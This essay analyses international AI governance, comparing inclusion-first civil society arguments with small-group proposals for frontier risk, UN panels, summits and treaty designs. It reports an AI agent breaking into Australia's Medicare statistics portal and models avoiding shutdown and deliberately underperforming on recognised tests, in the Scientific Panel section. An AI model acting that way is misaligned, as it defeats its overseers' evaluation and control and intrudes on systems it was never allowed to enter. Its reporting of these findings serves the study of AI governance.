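In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google and warned about the dangers of digital intelligence. When CNN asked him about other whistleblowers such as Gebru, he said that her concerns were less "existential" than his own, according to an open letter in Coding Rights' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*. Gebru and 15 other women and non-binary experts signed the letter, rejecting the premise "that only wealthy white men get to decide" what threatens society. They argued that the risk is already existential for a refugee who loses the right to asylum because of a racist border system.

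The argument is about power as well as respect, because how a risk is defined affects which remedy is chosen. If the main danger is a superintelligent machine, the companies that build such machines look like the natural experts, and governments may ask them to design the tests. The obvious remedy for wrongful arrests is to restrict the police and hold the software vendor liable. Hanna and Bender cite the "toothless voluntary commitments" that AI companies gave President Biden in the summer of 2023.

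Amba Kak, co-director of AI Now, told governments at the UN in September 2025 that companies have "every incentive" to exaggerate benefits and play down risks (*AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Gives Remarks Before the UN General Assembly*, 2025). The public therefore cannot rely on them "grading their own homework", she argued, let alone choosing the measures. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that campaigns for people in the Global South, complains that debates about AI safety tend to follow a "pro-industry approach". In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), it asks governments to replace voluntary promises with compulsory risk assessments before release and audits afterwards.

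A warning can be true and sincere even if companies benefit from it. Yoshua Bengio, an academic who co-chairs the UN's own Scientific Panel, has also written about extreme risks. People who fear catastrophe also need not favor voluntary rules. The Forum's audits would be just as useful for a model that might help someone build a weapon. The political claim is therefore strongest where companies both describe the danger and check their own response to it, and weaker where an independent regulator does the checking.

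### What affected people know

The claim about knowledge has a basis in philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when society cannot properly understand part of a group's experience because that group has had little influence on shared concepts. Her best-known example is sexual harassment, which women suffered long before they had a name for it. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, apply the idea to AI. They cite African scholars who warn that chatbots with a female persona could impose foreign expectations on women, much as colonial rule eroded women's rights. A safety test designed in California may have no category for that harm, so a model could pass and still cause it.

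Asking people can reveal such gaps. In 2025 the UK's Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI, in which more than 1,000 students gave their views over six weeks. Davies reports in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the students stressed their relationships with teachers and that the government changed its standards for AI in schools as a result. Davies works for an organisation that promotes such exercises, but the change in standards is a concrete outcome.

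Personal experience has limits as evidence. The people in SyRI's files did not know they were there, and a rejected job applicant cannot tell from her own case whether the software rejects women more often than men. Finding that out takes data and statisticians. Affected people are also no better placed than anyone else to judge a disaster that has never happened. Their knowledge does not replace measurement, but it is a good reason to include them when experts decide what to measure.

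### When the government is the source of the harm

Ethics advocates agree with the G77 that a few companies and countries hold too much power over AI, but disagree with it about what governments do with their own power. CIVICUS reports AI surveillance of journalists in Serbia, and objects that China's model of AI governance leaves civil society no role. Signatories of the 2023 letter wrote about governments that use technology "to surveil and oppress us". Some had gone into exile, and a UN seat for the government they fled would not give them a say in how AI is governed.

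Even a government that doesn't spy on its critics may bargain badly for its people. The Global Digital Justice Forum says powerful countries pressure developing ones into digital trade deals that are "not accountable to their citizens". Kak supports wider access to AI but warned the UN that the pursuit of sovereignty could "collapse into patronage for domestic business actors". For example, if a ministry used public money to buy chips for a well-connected company, the AI divide between countries might narrow while most citizens gained nothing.

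On 16 April 2026, 32 organisations wrote to the co-chairs of the Geneva Dialogue about how to give people outside government a real part in it. The signatories included Access Now, ARTICLE 19, Data Privacy Brasil, the Thai Netizen Network and Uganda's Unwanted Witness. Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains their demands:

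- at least half of the time in sessions for participants from outside government, with a chance to answer governments directly
- a civil society liaison to work with the co-chairs, possibly including on the summary
- background documents at least seven working days in advance
- money for travel and internet access, and help with visas
- published reports explaining how the organisers dealt with each contribution
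- protection against reprisals for taking part

The last demand matters most to people who criticise their own government in front of its ambassador and then have to go home. The demand for half the time is the hardest to meet. In a two-day meeting with twelve hours of sessions, it would leave the 163 delegations that came to Geneva with about two minutes each. Many G77 governments are already wary of outsiders and would be unlikely to accept that.

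The category of outsiders is a problem because it includes companies. The Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, asked the UN in April 2026 to distinguish civil society from other "non-state stakeholders", which have far more power and access. Without that distinction, the organisers could technically meet the demand by filling half the session with AI companies.

After Geneva, the five coalitions reported that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly. They again asked for help with visas, which will matter for the next Dialogue, in New York.

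Campaign groups are not elected either, and 32 of them cannot speak for everyone AI affects. Davies proposes a "Citizens' Track", in which assemblies around the world would discuss AI and report to the Dialogue. He cites a global assembly linked to the 2025 UN climate conference, in which 100 people chosen by lottery had more than 40 hours to learn about the subject. Such an assembly could tell governments things that neither diplomats nor campaigners know. But the British students had an effect because a ministry was writing standards that it could change, whereas the Dialogue does not write standards.

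## The rival case for small groups focused on catastrophic risk

Civil society groups want more people to take part when governments discuss AI, but many people who fear a catastrophe prefer smaller talks, at least on frontier AI. They would begin with the states and companies that could cause or stop a disaster, and bring in everyone else later or in a separate forum.

### Why a few states might be enough

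Very few organisations can build frontier AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites a 2023 estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a state-of-the-art model. Most of that computing power is in the United States and China. Brookings reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. If the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold their own developers to the same limits, the agreement would cover nearly all frontier training.

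Small groups should also be faster to set up, as Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their historical examples give this mixed support. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force quickly, but 52 governments also negotiated the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in about a month in late 1944. Two rivals can easily take longer to reach agreement than fifty states with similar aims.

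The need for secrecy is a better argument for small groups. Suppose a government laboratory finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Another government that wants to check this needs the questions and the model's answers, which are dangerous in themselves, and nobody would send them to all 193 UN member states. Trager and colleagues expect allied states to share more with each other, and to trust each other's judgement when they can't share. But a body that includes every state can still limit who sees sensitive material. After the Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency began to use intelligence from its member states, showing it to only a few staff members and punishing leaks.

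Small groups may also find it easier to check compliance. Frontier training needs thousands of chips in large data centres, which are much easier to find than code, and fewer parties means fewer buildings to inspect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, and each would verify compliance independently. The paper proposes limiting the number of parties to keep the agreement responsive.

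In a forum that works by consensus, states can agree only to what the most reluctant one will accept. That is why UN negotiators gave up first a resolution and then a declaration as the outcome of the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly can vote instead, as it did on the Scientific Panel, but a majority cannot make the United States comply.

Supporters of small groups also deny that their approach neglects poor countries. Hausenloy and colleagues expect developing countries to suffer some of the greatest damage from dangerous AI, and think these countries cannot restrain global companies on their own. A treaty that prevented a disaster would protect Malawi even if Malawi had not signed it. However, the states in the group would also host the companies that profit from AI. They would collect most of the gains from a risky model while the whole world shared the danger, so they might accept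 more risk than Malawi would. This objection applies even if very few countries can build frontier AI.

### What small groups have built

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and South Korea held the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the two meetings with the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI and the creation of national safety institutes, including those in the UK and the US.

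In Seoul, sixteen companies, including firms from China and the Middle East, also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each company would say what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It would not develop or release a model if it could not do so. The European Union later drew on these promises in its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

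Velasco and colleagues believe that the summits strengthened safety teams inside the companies. Their evidence comes partly from a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, and two of the 30 co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, so this is mostly a judgement by people close to the process. Oweke is less impressed and thinks the summits won political attention and money but struggled to turn promises into lasting results.

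The Seoul meeting also led to a network of safety institutes, which started work in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, in December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and made Britain its coordinator.

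The network works on how to test AI. Two institutes can get very different results from the same model if they give it different amounts of time or different tools. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the members' first best-practice guidance, completed in July 2026. The guidance advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. The Canadian institute separately recommends openness about methods but "selective disclosure" of hazardous material, such as test questions on biological weapons. Leaked questions could be misused, and developers could also train on them, which would invalidate the test.

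This is useful work that 193 diplomats could not have done, but it falls short of the joint oversight that supporters of small groups have in mind. The guidance is not binding, and China, one of the two countries that matter most, is not a member of the network. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says the centre will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". The network was not especially fast either. It produced the guidance 20 months after its launch, while the UN's Panel released a preliminary report ten months after the General Assembly created it, though the Panel's task was different because it was surveying existing research.

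The International AI Safety Report has probably had a wider influence. It grew out of the Bletchley summit and reviews what AI can do and what could go wrong, under the leadership of Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in 2026, according to Wiggin, a law firm. Participants in the Brookings discussion of July 2026 observed that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. They also thought that this report and the UN Panel's had brought different forums closer to agreement on what the risks are. Bengio also co-chairs the Panel, so he helps lead both the small-group and the universal assessments.

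The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. Its members agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and companies can report publicly on how they follow it. A wider group of countries, including Israel, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, supports the process voluntarily (*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). G7 officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but a month later G7 leaders left the process out of the texts they adopted at Évian.

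Everything on this list is voluntary. Small groups are supposed to be able to make stronger commitments than the UN, but so far their commitments have mostly been more technical rather than stronger.

### The summits after Paris

The third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, broke with the first two. The French hosts called it an "action" summit, which in practice meant adopting AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a leaked draft statement that barely touched on the aims of Bletchley. It also cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impacts and the United Nations. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he was "not here to talk about AI safety". Neither the United States nor Britain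 supported the final statement, according to eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade.

People who favour small groups can argue that the summits' agenda has grown too wide. The Paris summit had separate tracks on subjects such as culture and the future of work. The 2026 summit in New Delhi was larger still, and officials expected a quarter of a million people. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes New Delhi as too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement on governance and argues that smaller and regional meetings have better prospects.

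But the size of the summit does not explain what the United States did in Paris. A government that refuses to discuss existential risk with a hundred delegations may well refuse to discuss it with five. Any small group on frontier AI would have to include the United States, and the group would depend on American politics even more than the UN does.

The next summit is in Geneva in June 2027. Oweke saw early signs that Switzerland would return the focus to safety and security. According to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), the Swiss government has since chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with innovation and social progress as one priority and reliable, responsible AI as another. Safety will therefore share the agenda with innovation again.

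In July 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, published *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, a briefing on how to repair the series. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) welcome the wider participation in Paris and New Delhi but worry that it will crowd out sustained work on frontier AI. They want a more durable secretariat, an agenda that successive hosts coordinate, and technical meetings alongside the summits. They also renew the 2025 memo's main proposal to split the participants into two tracks.

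Under the 2025 plan, Track 1 would deal with advanced AI. States could qualify for it through their AI capabilities, their legal authority over leading developers, their concentration of expert talent or their regulations. Leading companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would invite a broader set of countries to discuss how AI can serve the public.

Track 1 would have most of the power. Its members would choose the hosts from among themselves, set their own agenda, and form the committee that could propose whom to invite to Track 2. Rwanda might get a good hearing on AI in hospitals but would have no say in what counts as an acceptable risk. The plan protects frontier safety from a crowded agenda, but countries that object to being consulted only on the benefits would see it as confirming their complaint.

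### Washington and Beijing on their own

The United States and China have started to form the smallest possible group. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also planned a dialogue on AI for November, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI.

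The Panel and the Dialogue cannot take up military AI, and the General Assembly's separate resolutions on it are not binding. The Shenzhen promise between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, to keep humans in charge of military AI could matter more, which is some evidence for the small-group approach. But neither side has explained how the promise will work, and Washington was tightening its ban on Chinese companies at the same time, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Limiting an agreement to two countries avoids the need for consensus among 193, but it does not resolve their distrust of each other.

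### Certified states that trade with one another

Trager and colleagues designed a system that a few states could start and others could join. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how states regulate civilian AI, then inspect each state's laws and its ability to enforce them. It would certify jurisdictions rather than companies.

In one version, a certified state would require three kinds of licence:

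- for developing and releasing any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations
- for companies that train such models, which would have to show that their systems are secure
- for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects

Trade restrictions would enforce the rules. Certified states would ban imports from uncertified places if the products rely on AI, and could also stop exporting chips and other inputs to those places. A state might have to write these bans into its own law before it could be certified. The bans would then apply automatically, and governments would need political will to stop them rather than to impose them, a task each would normally prefer to leave to the others. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could unravel if a large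 market left.

Aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits each country's safety oversight, and the American regulator can bar airlines based in countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force also judges whole countries, and the share complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. It is much harder to tell whether money laundering fell as a result.

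AI would be harder to police than aircraft. A customs officer can identify an airline but cannot tell whether a car's software engineers used an uncertified chatbot. The design also depends on the United States and China certifying each other. If China stayed out, a Kenyan start-up that had built its product on a Chinese open-weight model could lose its European customers, although neither Kenya nor the start-up had done anything unsafe.

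Each government would inspect its own companies, partly to keep trade secrets from foreign inspectors. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues recommend consulting all UN members and giving board seats to states with and without frontier AI. They suggest that the organisation may have to begin with a small group, but warn that if it stayed small, it would have less legitimacy and other states would be less likely to follow its standards.

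### A single laboratory for advanced AI

Hausenloy and colleagues go much further, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can outperform people at most valuable work. Member states would ban all other training runs above a threshold, which the proposal put at 10²⁴ operations in 2023, and order cloud companies to block them. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

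The laboratory would first try to build systems that match existing models but are provably safe. It would build more capable ones only if that worked, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme, with computers cut off from the internet, background checks, and prison for leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site, possibly Singapore.

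They acknowledge that one laboratory may find fewer good ideas than many competing ones, so they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They also acknowledge that a safety technique could make unsafe models more powerful if it leaked. They do not address whether governments would ever agree, though they imagine the United States and a few other countries starting with national bans.

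The threshold poses a further difficulty. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it over time, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same ability with less computation. Each reduction would put the threshold within reach of more companies and countries, so more countries would have to sign the ban for it to work. Dozens of models have already passed the 2023 threshold.

The two designs treat outsiders quite differently.

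| | Certification | Single laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who may train advanced models | Licensed companies in any certified state | The laboratory only |
| What a state must do to join | Adopt and enforce the minimum standards | Ban large training runs on its territory |
| What it gets | Access to members' AI markets, and help with regulation | A share of scientific discoveries, and later of profits |
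| What it may not get | Frontier companies' technical secrets | Access to the most advanced research |
| What happens if it stays out | Members refuse its AI products and may withhold chips | Members withhold AI chips, their designs and the machines that make them |

Membership in both the certification scheme and MAGIC would be open to all, which brings them closer to the inclusion-first view than their critics might expect. Hausenloy and colleagues also promise that MAGIC's benefits would be shared equitably, but leave the method for later. A poor country that joined the certification scheme could still build its own AI, whereas one that joined MAGIC would give up that option in return for the promised benefits and have little bargaining power if the laboratory's hosts withheld them.

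### What outsiders could do about it

Supporters of the inclusion-first view reply that states left out of an agreement can undermine it, for example by hosting development that the members have banned. This is not much of a threat if frontier training stays in the United States and China, because a developer that moved abroad would still need chips whose export the members could block. It becomes serious once capability spreads, because almost any country could then undermine the agreement. Trager and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and that a determined state can steal one.

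Outsiders can also withhold things that the builders need, and this reply holds even if only two countries build frontier AI. China used this kind of leverage when it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs and cut supplies to the United States and other countries, as Wu reports. But China would be in the small group anyway. Among other suppliers, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. The draft superintelligence treaty would let states with "specific leverage" join the council. So the argument supports a few extra seats, mostly for rich places. A mineral exporter could claim one only if buyers had no other source, and data gives most countries even less leverage because developers can usually find substitutes.

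The last reply is that states will refuse rules they did not help write. Oweke thinks many countries turned to the UN on AI to avoid depending on such rules. Their refusal would not stop the United States and China from limiting training at home, but it would matter for anything that needs action in other countries, such as arresting people who misuse a model or removing a dangerous one from local servers. Such action will become a larger part of the work as AI capability spreads. But states often obey rules they had no part in writing when ignoring them has serious consequences, as they do with the Financial Action Task Force's rules, and Trager and colleagues rely on the same pressure.

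## How much weight the inclusion camp gives to frontier risk

One reason to govern frontier AI through a small group is the fear that a universal forum would talk mostly about development and postpone discussion of catastrophic risks. What the UN's advisers wrote in 2024 supports that fear fairly well, but what its scientists wrote in 2026 does not. Member governments, however, still put capacity-building first.

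### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

While preparing *Governing AI for Humanity*, the Advisory Body heard from people who expected boundless benefits from AI and from people who feared extinction. Its members wrote that they could not tell which future was more likely, and concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks. This may have been the only focus they could share, since they included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Abeba Birhane, a researcher known for exposing racism and misogyny in AI training data.

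The members' near-term focus included serious harms. They urged states to finish a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and wanted a clear ban on relying on AI to select and attack targets by itself.

*Governing AI for Humanity* calls it "a fool's errand" to write a complete list of risks for a technology that changes so quickly. The report instead sorts risks by vulnerability, based on who could be harmed, where, and who should be accountable. Its categories cover individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. Children are its main example. A regulator who starts from "unsafe chatbots" might set one test for every product, while one who starts from children would also ask whether the design is addictive and how the company uses children's data, and would require developers to assess the effects on children before release.

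Asking who is vulnerable works well for the harms that ethics advocates describe, because it directs attention to people whom a general safety test could miss. It works less well for catastrophes. For example, it adds little for an engineered pandemic, since everyone is vulnerable. The method also has no step for estimating a harm's likelihood or severity. The Advisory Body's categories mention AI's interaction with chemical, biological and nuclear systems, and the stability of critical infrastructure, but have no entry for people losing control of an AI system.

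### What 348 experts feared in May 2024

The members also wanted to know what experts worried about, so the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy polled 348 of them from 68 countries between 13 and 25 May 2024. Staff first invited the office's own contacts and the Advisory Body's, including participants in its workshops. They then added experts whom the first respondents recommended, especially from regions that such exercises often miss. Respondents were split almost evenly between the UN's "Western European and Others" group (175) and elsewhere (173), but they were not a random sample. They represent people who already had some connection to the UN's work on AI, and their acquaintances.

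Respondents rated their concern about 14 kinds of harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows seven of these harms, with the share of all respondents who were "concerned" or "very concerned" and the average rating in each half of the sample.

| Harm | Share concerned | Western and Others | All other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
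| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control and ownership of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Wrong information from AI in critical fields, such as medicine | Over half | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of control | Under half | 2.95 | 3.28 |
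| Unintended interactions among AI systems | Under half | 3.04 | 2.98 |

Malicious use, one half of frontier risk, was therefore among the leading worries. Only loss of control came near the bottom.

The question's wording partly explains that, because it covered harms becoming substantially more serious or widespread "in the next 18 months". Disinformation was already common, and more than 70 countries held or planned national elections in 2024, so it was easy to foresee more of it by November 2025. Loss of control was mostly a later prospect. An expert who saw a 10 per cent chance of it over ten years, spread evenly, would see a chance of about 1.5 per cent within 18 months, and could honestly tick "slightly concerned" while thinking it the most important danger of all. The poll shows what experts expected soon, but not how they would divide attention between near-term and later risks.

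The 18-month limit applied to everyone, so it does not explain the differences between regions. Experts from outside the Western group worried more about unintended autonomous action, by about a third of a point. This was one of the two largest gaps in the poll, together with wrong information in critical fields. The average was about 3.3 in Africa, in Asia-Pacific and in Latin America alike. (It was 2.85 in Eastern Europe, but only 13 people answered from there.)

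Some of the gap may come from a general tendency among non-Western experts to worry more or to give higher ratings, since their averages were higher for 12 of the 14 harms. But the average gap across all 14 was only 0.13 points, so the gap on loss of control still stands out.

This is some evidence against the view that loss of control mainly worries rich countries. But the sample is too selective to establish that the Global South worries more about it. Experts there still ranked it thirteenth of the 14 harms, and Western experts ranked it last.

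### When the Advisory Body would reconsider

The Advisory Body named three developments that might justify reconsidering its decision against an international AI agency. The first was the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain. The second was the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state. The third was any sign of "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The members saw no such sign in the systems of the time.

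If risks became serious enough, the members wrote, it "might become necessary" for states to consider an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. It could set safety standards, investigate incidents, check whether countries kept their promises and coordinate emergency responses. Reaching that level of risk would start a discussion but would not oblige states to create the institution.

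Just before listing these developments, the members warned that AI is so fast, autonomous and opaque that waiting for a threat to emerge could make any response too late. This warning is hard to reconcile with a plan to wait for signs of a threat. To address this, they proposed watching for threats through regular scientific assessments and policy discussions, which would ensure "that the world is not surprised". The future scientific panel could also research whether an agency was needed.

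Early warning helps only if there is enough time to act on it, and the members' own precedents are not encouraging. They traced the control of chemical weapons from the Hague Conventions of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It took 94 years to get from the first limits to a comprehensive ban, and in that time a world war was fought with poison gas.

The tension is smaller than it first appears because the condition about control refers to the *prospect* of such systems, so states could act on good evidence that one was coming, before anyone had built it. Insisting on an agency that few states wanted might also have left the UN without the Panel and the Dialogue.

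But the members could have asked states to prepare without asking for an agency. For example, states could have agreed on who would judge whether a condition had been met, or drafted inspection rules to keep in reserve. The members came closest to this when they suggested that the proposed AI office begin by helping governments discuss risk thresholds and safety frameworks.

### What people asked the Global Dialogue to discuss

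Two years later, the organisers of the Geneva Dialogue asked governments and other groups what it should cover, and received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months of consultations. According to Brookings, governments were the only kind of respondent to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

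The format of the question, which the OECD's reply (2026) reproduces, limits what this ranking can show. Respondents chose up to four of the seven themes from resolution 79/325 that reflected their "priorities for urgent action and active engagement", but did not put them in order. The ranking presumably comes from counting how many respondents in each group chose each theme, so a government could choose both capacity-building and safety and add equally to both totals. Brookings reports the order but no percentages, so the gap between the two themes could be large or very small.

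The question also combined a subject's urgency with an organisation's plans to work on it, which can differ. The OECD explained that its selection reflected what it could contribute. Similarly, a ministry with hardly any computing power might choose capacity-building because it wants help there, whatever it thinks of the danger from frontier models.

A vote for safety could also have been about something other than frontier risk. The option was "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which covers a chatbot that gives bad medical advice as well as one that helps to make a weapon. Some civil society groups in the consultation had asked the Dialogue to look beyond nuclear and biological dangers, and they could still have chosen this theme with cybersecurity in mind. But someone worried about losing control of AI might have chosen the separate option of human oversight.

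Still, the clearer division is between governments and non-governmental respondents. The result does not suggest that wealthy countries want safety while everyone else wants development. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The rankings divide respondents by type, not region, so they cannot show what African civil society in particular preferred. But so many groups are unlikely to have put safety first without considerable support from the Global South.

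Despite that division, a country can build capacity and improve safety at the same time, for example by training specialists to test AI models. Buying chips for a national data centre or teaching officials to use chatbots also builds capacity but does little about frontier risk. Most of what the G77 asks for, including computing power, models, data and electricity, is of this second kind.

The Dialogue's agenda does not show how much weight the inclusion camp gives to frontier risk either. Safety had one of the four thematic sessions. The UN Innovation Network records that the co-chairs listed opportunities and divides as their first two areas of agreement, but they were following the order of the agenda.

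### What the Scientific Panel found in July 2026

A week before the Dialogue opened, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Much of its concern was about agents, AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The Panel found that scientists cannot guarantee that agents will obey their instructions, and that there is growing evidence of cases where they do not. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist.

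Developers test models to catch such problems before release, but models can increasingly recognise a test. Suppose a developer checks whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. If the model recognises the test, it can deliberately perform badly, with or without being told to. The developer would then release a dangerous model, believing it was safe. Researchers can look for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this works only if the text accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. They can also examine the model's internal activity, but outsiders studying a closed model can do this only if the company gives them deeper access.

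Governments depend on AI companies even for ordinary test results, because developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and official experts mainly see the data that the companies choose to share.

The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments can act now on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and find that it is too late to intervene. One study that the Panel cites found that the length of software task an AI agent can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, if researchers take a year to run and publish an experiment, the newest agents by then can complete tasks three to eight times as long as the tested agents could. The Advisory Body had made much the same point in 2024 as a general caution, and the Panel added measurements to support it.

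Its members were more guarded elsewhere. They accepted that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but found that researchers still poorly understand the size of the danger. They called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and saw promise in tests that change over time, monitoring of AI systems after release, and shared records of incidents.

The Panel treated frontier risk as one concern among several. Of its eight general findings, one concerns abilities that outpace measurement and governance, and another concerns agents. The other six cover concentration, unevenness in languages and data, the AI divide, the conditions that make AI useful, the erosion of shared facts, and human rights. The report discusses loss of control in the same chapter as e-waste and water use. Participants in the Brookings discussion nevertheless thought the report had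 extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security.

The report's findings on how AI risks affect the Global South may be its most useful part for the inclusion-first view. The Panel found that the Global South is especially exposed to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage and recover. Safeguards also work less well there. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as scams aimed at mobile money users in East Africa. The vulnerability approach handles frontier risk much better in this form, because it can identify who would have the weakest defences against a disaster, even though it can't estimate how likely one is.

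### An Australian health portal

Frontier AI can already cause trouble in countries that do not build it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN in September. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

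The known damage was small. Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He was angrier that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, as Kobie (2026) describes in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, and he told the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. OpenAI may not be responsible for all of the delay, since emails and texts reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also show delays and worries in Canberra.

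A break-in at a statistics website is better evidence about who bears the risk and who knows about it than about how likely a catastrophe is. Australia had no part in OpenAI's decisions about how to test or supervise the agent, but it owned the system the agent entered. It then depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened.

Australia is also better placed than most countries. It is rich, an American ally, and a member of the network of AI safety institutes, although that network has no duty to report incidents and so gave Australia no right to a warning. A poorer government with few security specialists would presumably be even less likely to notice a similar breach, and might have less success getting an explanation.

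The UN did no better when delegates met in Geneva in early July, after the breach and before Australia learned of it. The Advisory Body had wanted the Dialogue to be a place where states voluntarily share news of serious incidents, but states can do that only if developers have to tell them about the incidents first. European Union law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, according to the Panel, but no equivalent global duty exists.

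### Are the conditions for an agency now met?

The condition about control is the closest to being met. The Advisory Body asked only about the prospect of uncontrollable systems. That prospect exists in an ordinary sense of the word, because companies are giving agents more independence while nobody has a reliable method of controlling highly autonomous ones. The Panel did not find that anyone had built an uncontrollable system, and an agent that breaks into a website may still be one that its developer can switch off. The Panel also said that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the Panel thinks it makes loss of control more likely.

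AI agents can still be traced, but less reliably than before. Australia eventually learned whose agent had entered its portal, largely because OpenAI told it. The company had an identifiable agent, its own records and a reputation to protect. All three may be missing when someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it on rented computers. The model's original developer cannot monitor that use or take the model back. An agent run this way could be very hard to trace to anyone. The Panel wants rules on liability and incident reporting to address this problem of attribution.

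Signs of superintelligence are harder to judge, because the Advisory Body never said what would count as one. In some fields, AI already does things that skilled people had failed to do. The Panel describes a model that found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, which human reviewers had missed for 27 years. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. These results are signs of superintelligence if strength in a few important fields is enough, but the Panel's evidence does not establish that any system meets the stricter standard of surpassing people at nearly everything, since the Panel still found weaknesses in factual accuracy, physical tasks and less common languages.

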